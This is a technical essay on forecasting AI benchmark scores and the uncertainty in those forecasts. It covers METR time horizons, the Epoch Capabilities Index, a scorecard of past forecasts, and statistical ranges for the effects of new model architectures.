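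The two measurements in a pair typically differ by about 28%. If they are equally noisy, each has a standard deviation of about 19%, or a 95% range of a factor of 1.4 either way. This estimate comes from only five pairs and includes any effect of the software, but a factor of 1.4 is well below the factor of 2 or more in most of the published intervals. The estimate doesn't apply to horizons near the end of the test, where a few attempts can change the fitted curve a lot.

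Changing the tasks has a much larger effect. When METR moved to the current set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell by 57%. In March 2026, a correction to the fitting program lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Forecasters should therefore specify the task set, the version of the analysis, and what happens to the forecast if METR never publishes a figure. METR skips some releases, and a mid-2026 copy of its page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon.

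The pace of improvement is more certain than any single horizon, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

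However, equal proportional increases in the time tasks take humans may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the log of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the 2-to-30-minute range could make later progress look easier than it will be.

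By May 2026 METR had added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its next major update came in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgement.

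In one of the new tasks, models had to design an AI evaluation, and METR's staff didn't find any of the results useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These grades show progress but can't extend a trend measured in hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks without automatic checks to remain hard to establish. For now, forecasters who use the time horizon should state that their forecasts cover only tasks with checkable answers.

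### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining many benchmarks avoids relying on a single test that may run out of hard questions. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on one scale this way. The method comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who took different papers. In its basic form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$p_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

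where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the scores together gives a capability for every model, even if no two models took exactly the same tests.

$C_m$ is uncertain because a new model may have results on only a few benchmarks, the difficulty of a new benchmark is itself uncertain, and benchmarks that a model has nearly solved hardly help to estimate $C_m$. In 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model to get better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

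Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. If the uncertainty is roughly normal, 72% corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. A forecaster who fits a trend to the record-holders is therefore sometimes unsure which model held the record.

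The new method changed scores by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, but individual scores can differ by more between versions of the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points, while the November brief gives it 169. According to an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 3-point difference equals about 11 weeks of progress. A forecast of the index should state the index version or calculation date.

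Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that the results also depend on how the calculation adjusts perfect scores. In the basic formula, only a model with infinite capability would be expected to score exactly 100%, so a program that works with log odds has to replace that score with a slightly lower one. Using 99% gives log odds of 4.6 and using 99.9% gives 6.9, and the data don't determine which to use. The strongest models have the most perfect scores, so the choice probably matters most at the frontier, where forecasters need the index. They could check the effect by recalculating the trend with two or three different replacement values.

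### When the relation between compute and scores drifts

A forecaster who knows a model's compute could leave out the release date if the same compute always led to the same score. In *Prescriptive Scaling*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested this for the best attainable score at each level of compute. They fitted curves to earlier generations of models and checked them against later releases. The curves stayed mostly stable across tasks, except in mathematical reasoning, where the best attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising.

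For benchmarks that drift in this way, a forecast can use both compute and date:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\log C + c\,T$$

where $C$ is compute, $T$ is the release date and $c$ measures the drift. If a forecaster leaves out $c$ for a mathematics benchmark, the forecast will be too low, and increasingly so for later models. The drawback is that compute and date rise together, so the data may not separate $b$ from $c$ well. Their errors mostly cancel if both keep growing as before, but not if a developer releases an unusually small model or compute stops growing.

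The relation between loss and scores has also changed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on losses that OpenAI published for 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change in trend.

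Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better would raise benchmark scores without lowering the base model's loss. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities, as measured by the Epoch index among others, but hardly changed the loss. An outsider who learned the loss of an unreleased base model in 2026 would therefore still need a wide range to forecast its benchmark scores after post-training.

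### Forecasts published in advance

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. For June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.1% on the knowledge test MMLU. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. Both were above the forecasters' 90% ranges. The scores on the other two benchmarks, which tested video recognition and resistance to misleading images, were within the ranges. If each range had had a 90% chance of containing the result, and the four results had been independent, the probability of two or more misses would have been 5%.

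In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date, then converted that rating into a benchmark score. They tested the method on 38 earlier models before using it for agents. For the start of 2026, they predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified for the best agents and 54% for agents with a simple harness. By then, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 81%, and about 74% with the simple mini-SWE-agent harness. The first forecast was somewhat too high and the second much too low, although mini-SWE-agent may not match the simple harness they had in mind. They had warned that their method didn't account for models that compute for longer before answering.

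The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapidly accelerating progress published in April 2025, were too high. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario required 85% on SWE-bench by the end of the month, when the best score was about 75%. Another commenter read its graph as showing a four-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour.

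METR's original trend, published in March 2025, had time horizons doubling every six to seven months, which was too slow. It implied growth of 2.4 to 2.8 times over the next nine months, but horizons grew by about six times. METR still defends the long-run slope, which it extrapolated to a horizon of one working month in 2030.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a record time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the figure a little because recent progress might have been faster. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too low and guessed the record would pass 100 hours by December. METR's tasks at the time could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and nearly all of the original range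 is above that level. The range was probably too narrow, but it can't be scored yet.

In the most recent case, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index in November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues describe this as higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. The score was 5 points above Astra's, equal to about four months of progress at 14 points a year. The brief gives no range around the trend, so we can tell that the trend's prediction was too low, but not whether the error was unusually large.

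| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, MATH, 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low, outside the 90% range |
| Steinhardt's contest, MMLU, 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low, outside the 90% range |
| METR's trend, growth over nine months of 2025 | 2.4× to 2.8× | About 6× | Too low |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench, 2025 | 85% | About 75% | Too high |
| *AI 2027*, 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | Little more than 1 hour | Too high |
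| Pimpale and colleagues, best agents, start of 2026 | 87% | About 81% | Too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple harness, start of 2026 | 54% | About 74% | Too low |
| Epoch trend, November 2026 | Below 174 | 174 | Too low |
| Cotra, time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | Not yet known | Probably too low |

Excluding Cotra's, five forecasts were too low and three were too high. That split could easily be chance, and striking misses attract more attention than accurate forecasts. The sizes of the errors are more informative. The largest by far was an underestimate of 38 points on MATH, and two of the three overestimates came from a scenario that assumed progress would speed up. A forecaster who simply extends a past trend should probably leave more room above the central forecast than below it.

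The five forecasts of percentage scores also give a rough idea of how wide a range should be. Their root-mean-square error on the logit scale is 1.03, over periods of a few months to a year. For a central forecast of 70%, this gives an 80% range of about 34% to 91%. Without the MATH forecast, the range narrows to 47% to 86%. Five errors from three sources are too few to determine the width precisely, but they give little support to a range of ±5 points for a benchmark score a year ahead.

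## Setting the range for a new architecture

Curves fitted to older models describe the effects of compute and data, but not the effect of a new architecture. A forecaster can estimate the likely range of that effect from the effects of earlier architectures, then narrow it with pilot runs of the new one.

### Before any pilot runs

With no results at all, the forecaster can treat the new architecture as one more draw from the distribution that produced the past ones. Medical researchers face the same problem when they have several studies of a treatment, each with a different true effect, and want to predict the effect in the next study. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a prediction interval for this case. Applied to architectures, it is

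$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of past architectures, $\hat\mu$ is their average effect, $\text{SE}(\hat\mu)$ is the standard error of that average, and $\hat\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects. The multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with $k-2$ degrees of freedom. Higgins and colleagues describe $k-2$ as a compromise, since other statisticians have suggested $k-4$ and $k-1$.

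Suppose a forecaster fits one curve to the scores of many models and finds that eight past architectures sit −9, −6, −3, −1, +1, +3, +6 and +9 points from it. These offsets average zero, with a standard deviation of 6 points and a standard error of 6/√8, or 2.1. Combining the two gives √(6² + 2.1²), or 6.4. For $k$ architectures, using $k-2$ degrees of freedom (six here) makes $t$ 2.447 and the 95% range for a new architecture ±15.6 points. Using $k-1$ gives ±15.1. Both ranges cover only the architecture effect and exclude noise and extrapolation error.

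The number of past architectures matters a lot when it is small:

| Past architectures | 95% range with $k-2$ | 95% range with $k-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±88 | ±30 |
| 5 | ±21 | ±18 |
| 8 | ±15.6 | ±15.0 |
| 12 | ±13.9 | ±13.7 |
| 20 | ±12.9 | ±12.9 |

Measured effects vary more than true ones because they include noise from testing, training and the fitted curve. If each of the eight effects has a standard error of 2.5 points, the true standard deviation is √(6² − 2.5²), or 5.5 points, and the range narrows to ±14.3. The forecaster then adds the noise in the new model's score.

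The confidence interval for the average effect is much narrower, at ±5.2 points here, but it isn't a range for a new architecture. In Higgins and colleagues' example of 14 studies of people with eating disorders, the 95% interval for the average effect runs from 0.19 to 0.53, well above zero, while the interval for the effect in a new study runs from −0.01 to 0.74.

The hardest choice is which past architectures to include. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained about a hundred models, mostly variants of the Transformer. This is the standard language-model design, in which attention layers let each word draw on the other words in the text. Twelve designs at the "Base" size have scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, that range from 53.4 to 74.5. Their standard deviation is 7.6 points, which gives a range of ±17.6 for a thirteenth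 design. (Their compute differs by a factor of up to 2.5, so part of the spread isn't due to architecture.)

Five of the twelve designs, the ordinary Transformer and four variants of it, score between 70.5 and 74.5. Their standard deviation is 1.6 points, which gives a range of only ±5.7. That range is too narrow because it comes from grouping the designs after seeing their scores. But Tay and colleagues found that designs with fewer changes to the Transformer tend to scale like it. A forecaster could sort past designs by whether they replace the attention mechanism, before looking at their scores, and use only the group that matches the new design.

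### How much model families differ

Eight is a small sample, and public leaderboards contain far more models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, by Cai, Cui and colleagues, uses scores from 285 models in 170 families on 12 benchmarks. It gives each family a random effect, which raises or lowers the abilities of all its members by the same amount. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, each ability is

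$$\theta = \alpha_{\text{family}} + \beta_1 \ln N + \beta_2 \ln D + \beta_3 \ln N \ln D$$

There are four abilities: mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. The expected score on a benchmark is then

$$g + \frac{1-g}{1 + e^{-(\lambda\cdot\theta + b)}}$$

where $g$ is the score from guessing, $b$ sets how easy the benchmark is, and the loadings $\lambda$ determine how much each ability matters for it. Actual scores scatter around this expectation according to a beta distribution, which keeps them between 0 and 100%.

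The prediction interval for a new model comes from simulation:

1. Draw a plausible set of values for the shared parameters from the uncertainty in the fit.
2. Draw a plausible family effect, given the scores of the family's other members.
3. Draw a score from the beta distribution that these values imply.
4. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores.

Cai and colleagues tested this method on models such as Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B, and nearly all the 95% intervals contained the actual scores. But the data included smaller models from each test model's family, so the estimate of the family effect in step 2 was good. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on a model from a new family.

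For a family with no members in the data, step 2 has to draw from the distribution of all family effects. The model sets the standard deviation of that distribution to 1 for each ability, which can be converted into an equivalent change in compute. In mathematics, $\beta_1$ is 0.432 and $\beta_2$ is 0.774. Ignoring the small interaction term, ten times the compute, split equally between size and data, raises mathematical ability by 1.39. One standard deviation between families therefore has the same effect as about five times the compute, and a 95% range for an unseen family covers the effect of having about 26 times more or less compute.

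The range in percentage points depends on the benchmark's loading. Suppose the central forecast is 70%, guessing earns no points, and the benchmark depends on one ability. The family effect then gives a range of 25% to 94% with a loading of 1, and 47% to 86% with a loading of 0.5. Both are wider than the ±15 points from the eight-architecture example.

These ranges are probably too wide for a lab that changes only its architecture. The framework defines a family by shared architecture, data and training methods, and counts fine-tuned versions as separate families, so many of the 170 families share an architecture with another. Families also average fewer than two models. When a family has only one, the framework can't separate that model's individual variation from the family's effect.

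Cai and colleagues also compared prediction errors with and without a family term, averaged over the benchmarks:

| Method | Mean absolute error without family term | With family term |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 14.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Size, tokens and their interaction | 11.0 points | 6.1 points |

Knowing the family removed about two thirds of the error in the first row and nearly half in the second. The benefit varied widely by benchmark. The error fell from 22.7 to 4.1 points on the science test GPQA but did not improve on MATH. The paper describes the test families as absent from the fitted data, but a family term can't be estimated for an absent family, so these figures are best read as a rough measure of how much accuracy a forecaster loses by not knowing the family.

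### Efficiency as the main difference

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had earlier suggested a simpler description of these differences. They analysed 77 models from 21 families and found that a single general ability explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, while three abilities together explained about 97%. Within each family, general ability rose almost linearly with the log of compute. They concluded that families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into ability.

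A forecaster can use the fitted lines to convert one family's compute into another's. A Qwen1.5 model trained with $10^{23}$ operations has the same general ability as a Llama 2 model trained with 2.6 times as many, while a BLOOM model trained with $10^{23}$ operations matches a Llama 2 model trained with a third as many. These families are all Transformers trained on different data, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of architecture. The method would work equally well for two architectures trained on the same data.

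Expressing an architecture effect as a multiple of compute is useful because the same multiple can apply to many benchmarks. If a score rises by 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a standard deviation of 6 points between architectures corresponds to a factor of 2.5 in compute. On a benchmark where scores rise by only 5 points per tenfold increase, perhaps because most models are near the top, the same factor corresponds to 2 points. The forecaster can therefore collect past effects from different benchmarks as compute multiples and convert them to points on the benchmark being forecast.

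The efficiency gap can change with scale, though. By $5\times10^{23}$ operations, the advantage of Qwen1.5 over Llama 2 has fallen from 2.6 times to 2.0 times, because Qwen1.5's line is less steep. Ruan and colleagues give each family its own slope, ranging from 0.13 to 0.58 per tenfold increase in compute. Some of that range probably comes from weaker families whose scores are close to what guessing would give, where extra compute has little visible effect. Cai and colleagues assume the same slopes for every family and list varying slopes as future work.

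If slopes do vary, past effects measured on small models are too narrow a guide to a large one. With a standard deviation of $\tau_b$ between slopes, in points per order of magnitude of compute, the variance of the architecture effect at a distance of $d$ orders of magnitude is

$$\tau^2 + d^2\tau_b^2$$

as long as slopes and starting levels are unrelated. With $\tau$ at 6 points and $\tau_b$ at 3, the standard deviation at 100 times the compute is 8.5 points, and the range from eight past architectures widens from ±15.6 to ±22.

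### Combining precedent with pilot runs

A few pilot runs can narrow this range considerably. The lab trains small models of the new design and matching ones of a familiar design, and measures the average gap $y$ between their scores. If past architectures suggest an effect of $m$ with variance $P$, and the gap estimates the effect at the target's size with variance $v$, the combined estimate weights each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

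$$\hat a = \frac{m/P + y/v}{1/P + 1/v}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat a) = \frac{1}{1/P + 1/v}$$

In the eight-architecture example, $m$ is zero and $P$ is 6.4², or 40.5. Suppose the pilots of the new design score 5 points higher than their matches. The result depends on how reliable that gap is as a guide to the large model:

| Standard deviation of pilot evidence | Weight on pilots | Estimated effect | 95% range |
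|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 39% | +1.9 | ±9.8 |
| 4 points | 72% | +3.6 | ±6.6 |
| 2 points | 91% | +4.6 | ±3.7 |

The ranges are slightly too narrow because they use the normal multiplier of 1.96 even though $P$ comes from only eight architectures. The estimate is always smaller than the measured 5 points because a large gap in a few small runs is partly due to chance. Higgins and colleagues use the same weighting to improve a single study's estimate with evidence from the other studies.

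The variance of the pilot evidence has two parts:

$$v = \frac{s^2}{n} + \sigma_{\text{transfer}}^2$$

Here $s$ is the noise in the gap between one pair of pilots, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $\sigma_{\text{transfer}}$ is the transfer error, or how much the true gap tends to change between the pilots' size and the target's. Training more pairs reduces only the noise. If each pilot's score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the noise is 2.8 points for one pair and 1.4 for the average of four. With a transfer error of 3.7 points, the total for four pairs is 4.0. Training 16 pairs instead lowers the total only to 3.8 and narrows the final range from ±6.6 to ±6.4. The first few pairs still matter, because changing the seed alone can move a small model's score by several points.

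A lab with pilot runs at several sizes can fit a curve to the new architecture. The curve then already includes the architecture effect, and adding it again would count it twice. The remaining error comes from extrapolating the curve, which the forecaster can still check against precedent. If the curve implies an effect three times as large as that of any earlier design, the forecaster should recheck the pilot runs before relying on them.

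Unequal tuning can bias the measured gap between two designs. Each design has its own best learning rate (the size of the correction at each training step) and batch size. Reusing the old design's settings puts the new one at a disadvantage, while tuning only the new design exaggerates its gain. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers three levels of comparison for this reason. In the first, which needs the least compute, a lab trains one model of the new design at each of five compute budgets, using the old design's settings. The second adds several model sizes at each budget, and the third also adds tuning of the learning rate and batch size.

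Proper tuning takes a lot of compute. The search for good settings for one 1B design took about $1.6\times10^{22}$ operations, compared with $1.5\times10^{21}$ for a single run with the chosen settings. Scaling laws for the settings are only a starting point, since the predicted best learning rates differed from the measured ones by 23% to 35% on average. A forecaster who reads that a new design beat its baseline should therefore check how much tuning each received.

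### Whether small-scale advantages last

The transfer error depends on how well gaps between small models predict gaps between large ones. In the study by Tay and colleagues, the small-model gaps were often poor predictors. The table shows how far each design scored above or below the ordinary Transformer on SuperGLUE at four sizes.

| Design | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | +2.7 | +0.1 | −2.5 | −6.3 |
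| GLU-Transformer | +2.1 | +0.5 | −4.0 | +1.4 |
| MoS-Transformer | +1.8 | −0.1 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| Evolved Transformer | +0.9 | −3.5 | −1.2 | −3.2 |
| Lightweight convolutions | −5.4 | −10.4 | −12.7 | −17.4 |
| Funnel Transformer | −6.8 | −11.1 | −11.2 | −13.5 |
| MLP-Mixer | −10.2 | −15.9 | −30.5 | −22.6 |

Four of the seven designs beat the ordinary Transformer at the Small size, but only one still did at XL, which uses about 17 times the compute. All seven did worse relative to the Transformer at XL than at Small. A forecast that kept each gap the same would have had a root-mean-square error of 8 points, making this the least reliable case in the table of pilot evidence.

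That figure is rough. Compute at XL ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 times the Transformer's, and Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled the largest Switch model badly. All seven gaps are also measured against the same Transformer scores, so one lucky Transformer run at XL would lower every gap in the last column. Even so, luck can't easily explain drops of 12 points for the convolutions and the MLP-Mixer. Both replace attention, while the three designs closest to the Transformer changed by about 4 points or less.

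More recent studies mostly compare Transformers with designs that use less attention. A state-space model such as Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updates it with each word, which takes less computation than looking back at every earlier word. A hybrid combines similar layers with attention layers. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fits scaling laws to three designs with 60 million to 760 million parameters: a Transformer, a purely recurrent model, and a hybrid in which every fourth layer uses attention.

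The exponents of the three curves were statistically indistinguishable, but the hybrid had a clearly smaller data coefficient $B$. In the two-term loss formula, data contributes $B/D^\beta$ to the loss. If two designs have the same $\beta$, the one with the larger $B$ needs

$$\left(\frac{B_{\text{old}}}{B_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

times as much data to reach the same value of this term, however large the models are. The hybrid's advantage would then last at any scale.

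Equal exponents are hard to establish with small models, though. A design whose data term is 5% lower at the pilots' size would lose that advantage with 1,000 times the data if its exponent were smaller by 0.0074. Even the refit of the Chinchilla data had a standard error of 0.02 for $\beta$. Exponents that look the same therefore support a central forecast in which the advantage lasts, but they don't justify leaving out the transfer error.

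*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) uses larger models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, and includes both Transformers and Mamba. Its five compute budgets run from $2\times10^{19}$ to $4\times10^{20}$ operations. This 20-fold range is wide enough to reveal a large difference in slope, but training a model with $10^{25}$ operations would take 25,000 times the largest budget.

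Wang and colleagues tested such forecasts on two current hybrids. The Qwen3.5 design has three recurrent layers for each layer of full attention, and the OLMo3 design has three layers that attend only to nearby text. The researchers fitted curves to the losses of models trained with up to $10^{20}$ operations, then trained two larger models of each design with up to about ten times that compute. All four forecasts were within 0.5% of the actual loss. The losses were lower than forecast for both Qwen3.5 models and higher for both OLMo3 models, so the errors add up when the forecasts are used to estimate the gap between the designs. For the largest model of each design, the combined error is about 0.02.

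Wang and colleagues also trained a 1B model of each design on 150 billion tokens, more than ten times as many tokens per parameter as in the fitted runs. The curves predicted that the Qwen3.5 design would have a loss 0.026 lower than the OLMo3 design, and the actual difference was 0.050. The difference may have been larger than predicted because they tuned the settings for Qwen3.5 and reused them for OLMo3. The Qwen3.5 model's loss was 0.024 higher at the learning rate taken from the curve than at the one they chose.

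Gaps in benchmark scores changed even more between stages of training. On a broad set of base-model tests, Qwen3.5 led OLMo3 by 1.7 points after the main training and by 5.8 points after a further 10 billion tokens with longer texts. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, and before the extra training both models scored close to chance on them, which left little room for a gap. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, Qwen3.5 led by 21 points at the longest length. Wang and colleagues avoid comparing the two designs directly because OLMo3 had 16% less compute, untuned settings and different evaluation software. The figures still suggest that the gap on one kind of test can be a poor estimate of the gap on another.

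The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean all its parameters or only the active ones, because the model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each word. The Base version of the Switch Transformer, an early model of this kind, has 2 billion parameters but uses about as much compute per word as an ordinary Transformer with 223 million. It scored 74.1 on SuperGLUE. A curve drawn through the ordinary Transformers' scores predicts 80.6 from its total parameters and 74.4 from its compute. The architecture therefore appears to lower the score by 6.5 points when size is measured by total parameters, but by only 0.3 points when it is measured by compute. Forecasters should use compute for both the new architecture and past ones.

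### Whether the same loss gives the same score

Pilot models of a new architecture are often too weak for forecasters to fit the curve that converts loss into a benchmark score, so forecasters have to borrow the curve from an older architecture. In the backtests in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed curves were much less accurate on unfamiliar model families, but those families differed in more than architecture.

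In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) separated the possible causes by changing one part of the training at a time. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints to compare the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The curve relating the two losses moved substantially when they changed the training data, but hardly moved when they switched from Llama, a Transformer, to Mamba. The table shows models of about 420 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens.

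| Training data | Average benchmark loss, Mamba | Average benchmark loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 4.75 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted) | 4.70 | 4.68 |

The choice of data changed the benchmark loss by up to 0.9, while the choice of architecture changed it by at most 0.16. A lab that changes its architecture but not its data can therefore reuse its old curve with more confidence than an outsider can use another company's curve.

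However, a small difference in loss isn't always a small difference in score. On FineWeb-Edu, the Llama model had lower average loss on general text but higher loss on the benchmarks, with a gap of 0.46 on the science test ARC-Easy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss only on the correct answers, which leaves out the probabilities of the wrong options. Their Mamba models never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, so the results can't show whether Mamba and Llama would get the same scores there.

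Larger departures from the Transformer can break the link altogether. Several models in Tay and colleagues' study reached almost the same loss during pretraining and then scored very differently after fine-tuning:

| Model | Pretraining loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer Large | 1.61 | 78.3 |
| Evolved Transformer Large | 1.62 | 77.1 |
| Switch Transformer XL | 1.62 | 75.2 |
| Funnel Transformer XL | 1.61 | 68.0 |
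| MLP-Mixer XL | 1.61 | 58.9 |

A borrowed curve would have been about right for the Evolved Transformer and 19 points too high for the MLP-Mixer. Tay and colleagues explain that SuperGLUE tasks generally require comparing separate parts of the input, such as a question and a passage, and that convolutional designs are poorly suited to this. Mamba can carry information from one part of a text to another, though less precisely than attention does, which may be why it stayed close to Llama's curve. The texts in that comparison were also short, at most about 3,000 tokens.

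The training method can also change the relation between loss and accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite Saunshi and colleagues (2024), who found a different relation when they built up a model's depth gradually during training. For some designs, even the loss is a different quantity. A diffusion language model starts from masked or noisy text and fills in many words at once over several rounds. Its developers can usually calculate only an upper bound on its loss, so using that number with a Transformer's curve would predict too low a score, even if the diffusion model were as good as the Transformer.

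The check that takes the least compute is to compare pilots of the old and new designs at the same loss. If their scores agree on a benchmark that both can already partly solve, reusing the old curve is reasonable. If the scores differ by several points, the forecaster should treat the difference as a separate architecture effect with its own transfer error. If every pilot scores at chance, the check is uninformative, and the range has to stay close to the one based on precedent.

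### When precedent is a poor guide

All of this assumes that the new architecture is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that the forecaster has no prior reason to expect it to do better or worse. Conformal ranges rest on the same assumption. Higgins and colleagues stress that exchangeability is a judgement and doesn't require the studies to be a random sample. Cai and colleagues likewise describe their distribution of family effects as a modelling tool, since nobody drew the 170 families from a larger population.

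The judgement is often doubtful for architectures. Designers borrow from each other, so eight designs that share most of their parts provide less information than eight independent ones. Designers also choose a new design because they expect it to do better, which is a reason to expect its effect to be above the average effect of past designs.

Unpublished failures distort the sample further. Wang and colleagues note that company reports rarely document which ideas the developers abandoned, or why. If true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 6 points, and developers publish only the designs with positive effects, the published effects average +4.8 points with a standard deviation of 3.6. Eight published effects would typically give a 95% range of about −5 to +14, which contains the effects of only 77% of all new designs.

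Published designs are a fair comparison for a huge model that a lab trains with a new architecture, because the lab has usually tested the design on small models first, so it has passed a similar filter. They are too favourable a comparison for a design that a research group has just proposed, and the forecaster should lower the centre of the range and widen it.

Even an ideal sample of eight would leave the standard deviation very uncertain. If the measured value is 6 points, the true one could be from 4.0 to 12.2. At 12.2, the ±15.6 range would contain at most about 80% of new effects. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* recommends caution with these intervals even when their coverage is about right on average. A forecaster has only one set of past architectures and can't tell whether the range calculated from it is too narrow.

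The interval formula also assumes that the true effects are normally distributed, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains. The central limit theorem doesn't justify this assumption, because a new architecture's effect is a single effect and not an average. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution and puts at least 95% of effects within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. For a standard deviation of 6 points, that is ±27 points, even with the mean and standard deviation known exactly.

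A less extreme remedy is a distribution with heavier tails. Suppose the forecaster gives a 90% chance that the new design is like the others, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and a 10% chance of a real break with precedent, with a standard deviation of 20:

| Level | Like the others for certain | With a 10% chance of a break |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | ±8.2 | ±9.2 |
| 95% | ±12.5 | ±16.5 |
| 99% | ±16.5 | ±33 |

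Allowing for a break barely widens the range at the 80% level but doubles its width at 99%. It also lets strong pilot evidence override precedent. If well-matched pilots of several sizes show a 20-point gain, the normal formula shrinks the estimate towards zero by the same proportion as it would a 5-point gain. The mixture treats such a large gain as a sign of a break and leaves it almost unchanged. However, both the 10% and the 20 points are guesses, and a forecaster would need results from dozens of new architectures to check them.

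An asymmetric range can help when scores are likely to fall further from the forecast on one side than the other. Among Tay and colleagues' twelve Base models, the best scored half a point above the ordinary Transformer and the worst 21 points below it. The symmetric 95% range for a thirteenth design runs from 48 to 83, so its upper end is 9 points above the best score in the sample. A range with less room at the top would have fitted those designs better. For a model that a leading developer has decided to release, more room at the top may be better, since the developer can abandon a bad design but has no reason to hold back an unexpectedly good one. Estimating each side separately leaves about half the data for each, and a forecaster who widens the wrong side will do worse than with a symmetric range.

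The remaining option is to decline to forecast. This is reasonable when the design has no close precedent, no pilots exist, and a realistic range would cover most of the scale. But the people who asked for the forecast must still decide, and they will probably rely on their own guess or on the old curve with no allowance for the new design. Declining also makes a forecaster's track record look better than it should, because the record omits the hardest cases. A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by publishing the wide range immediately, stating the probability of a break from the old curve separately, and naming the pilot results that would narrow the range.

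## Combining the errors, using the range and judging the result

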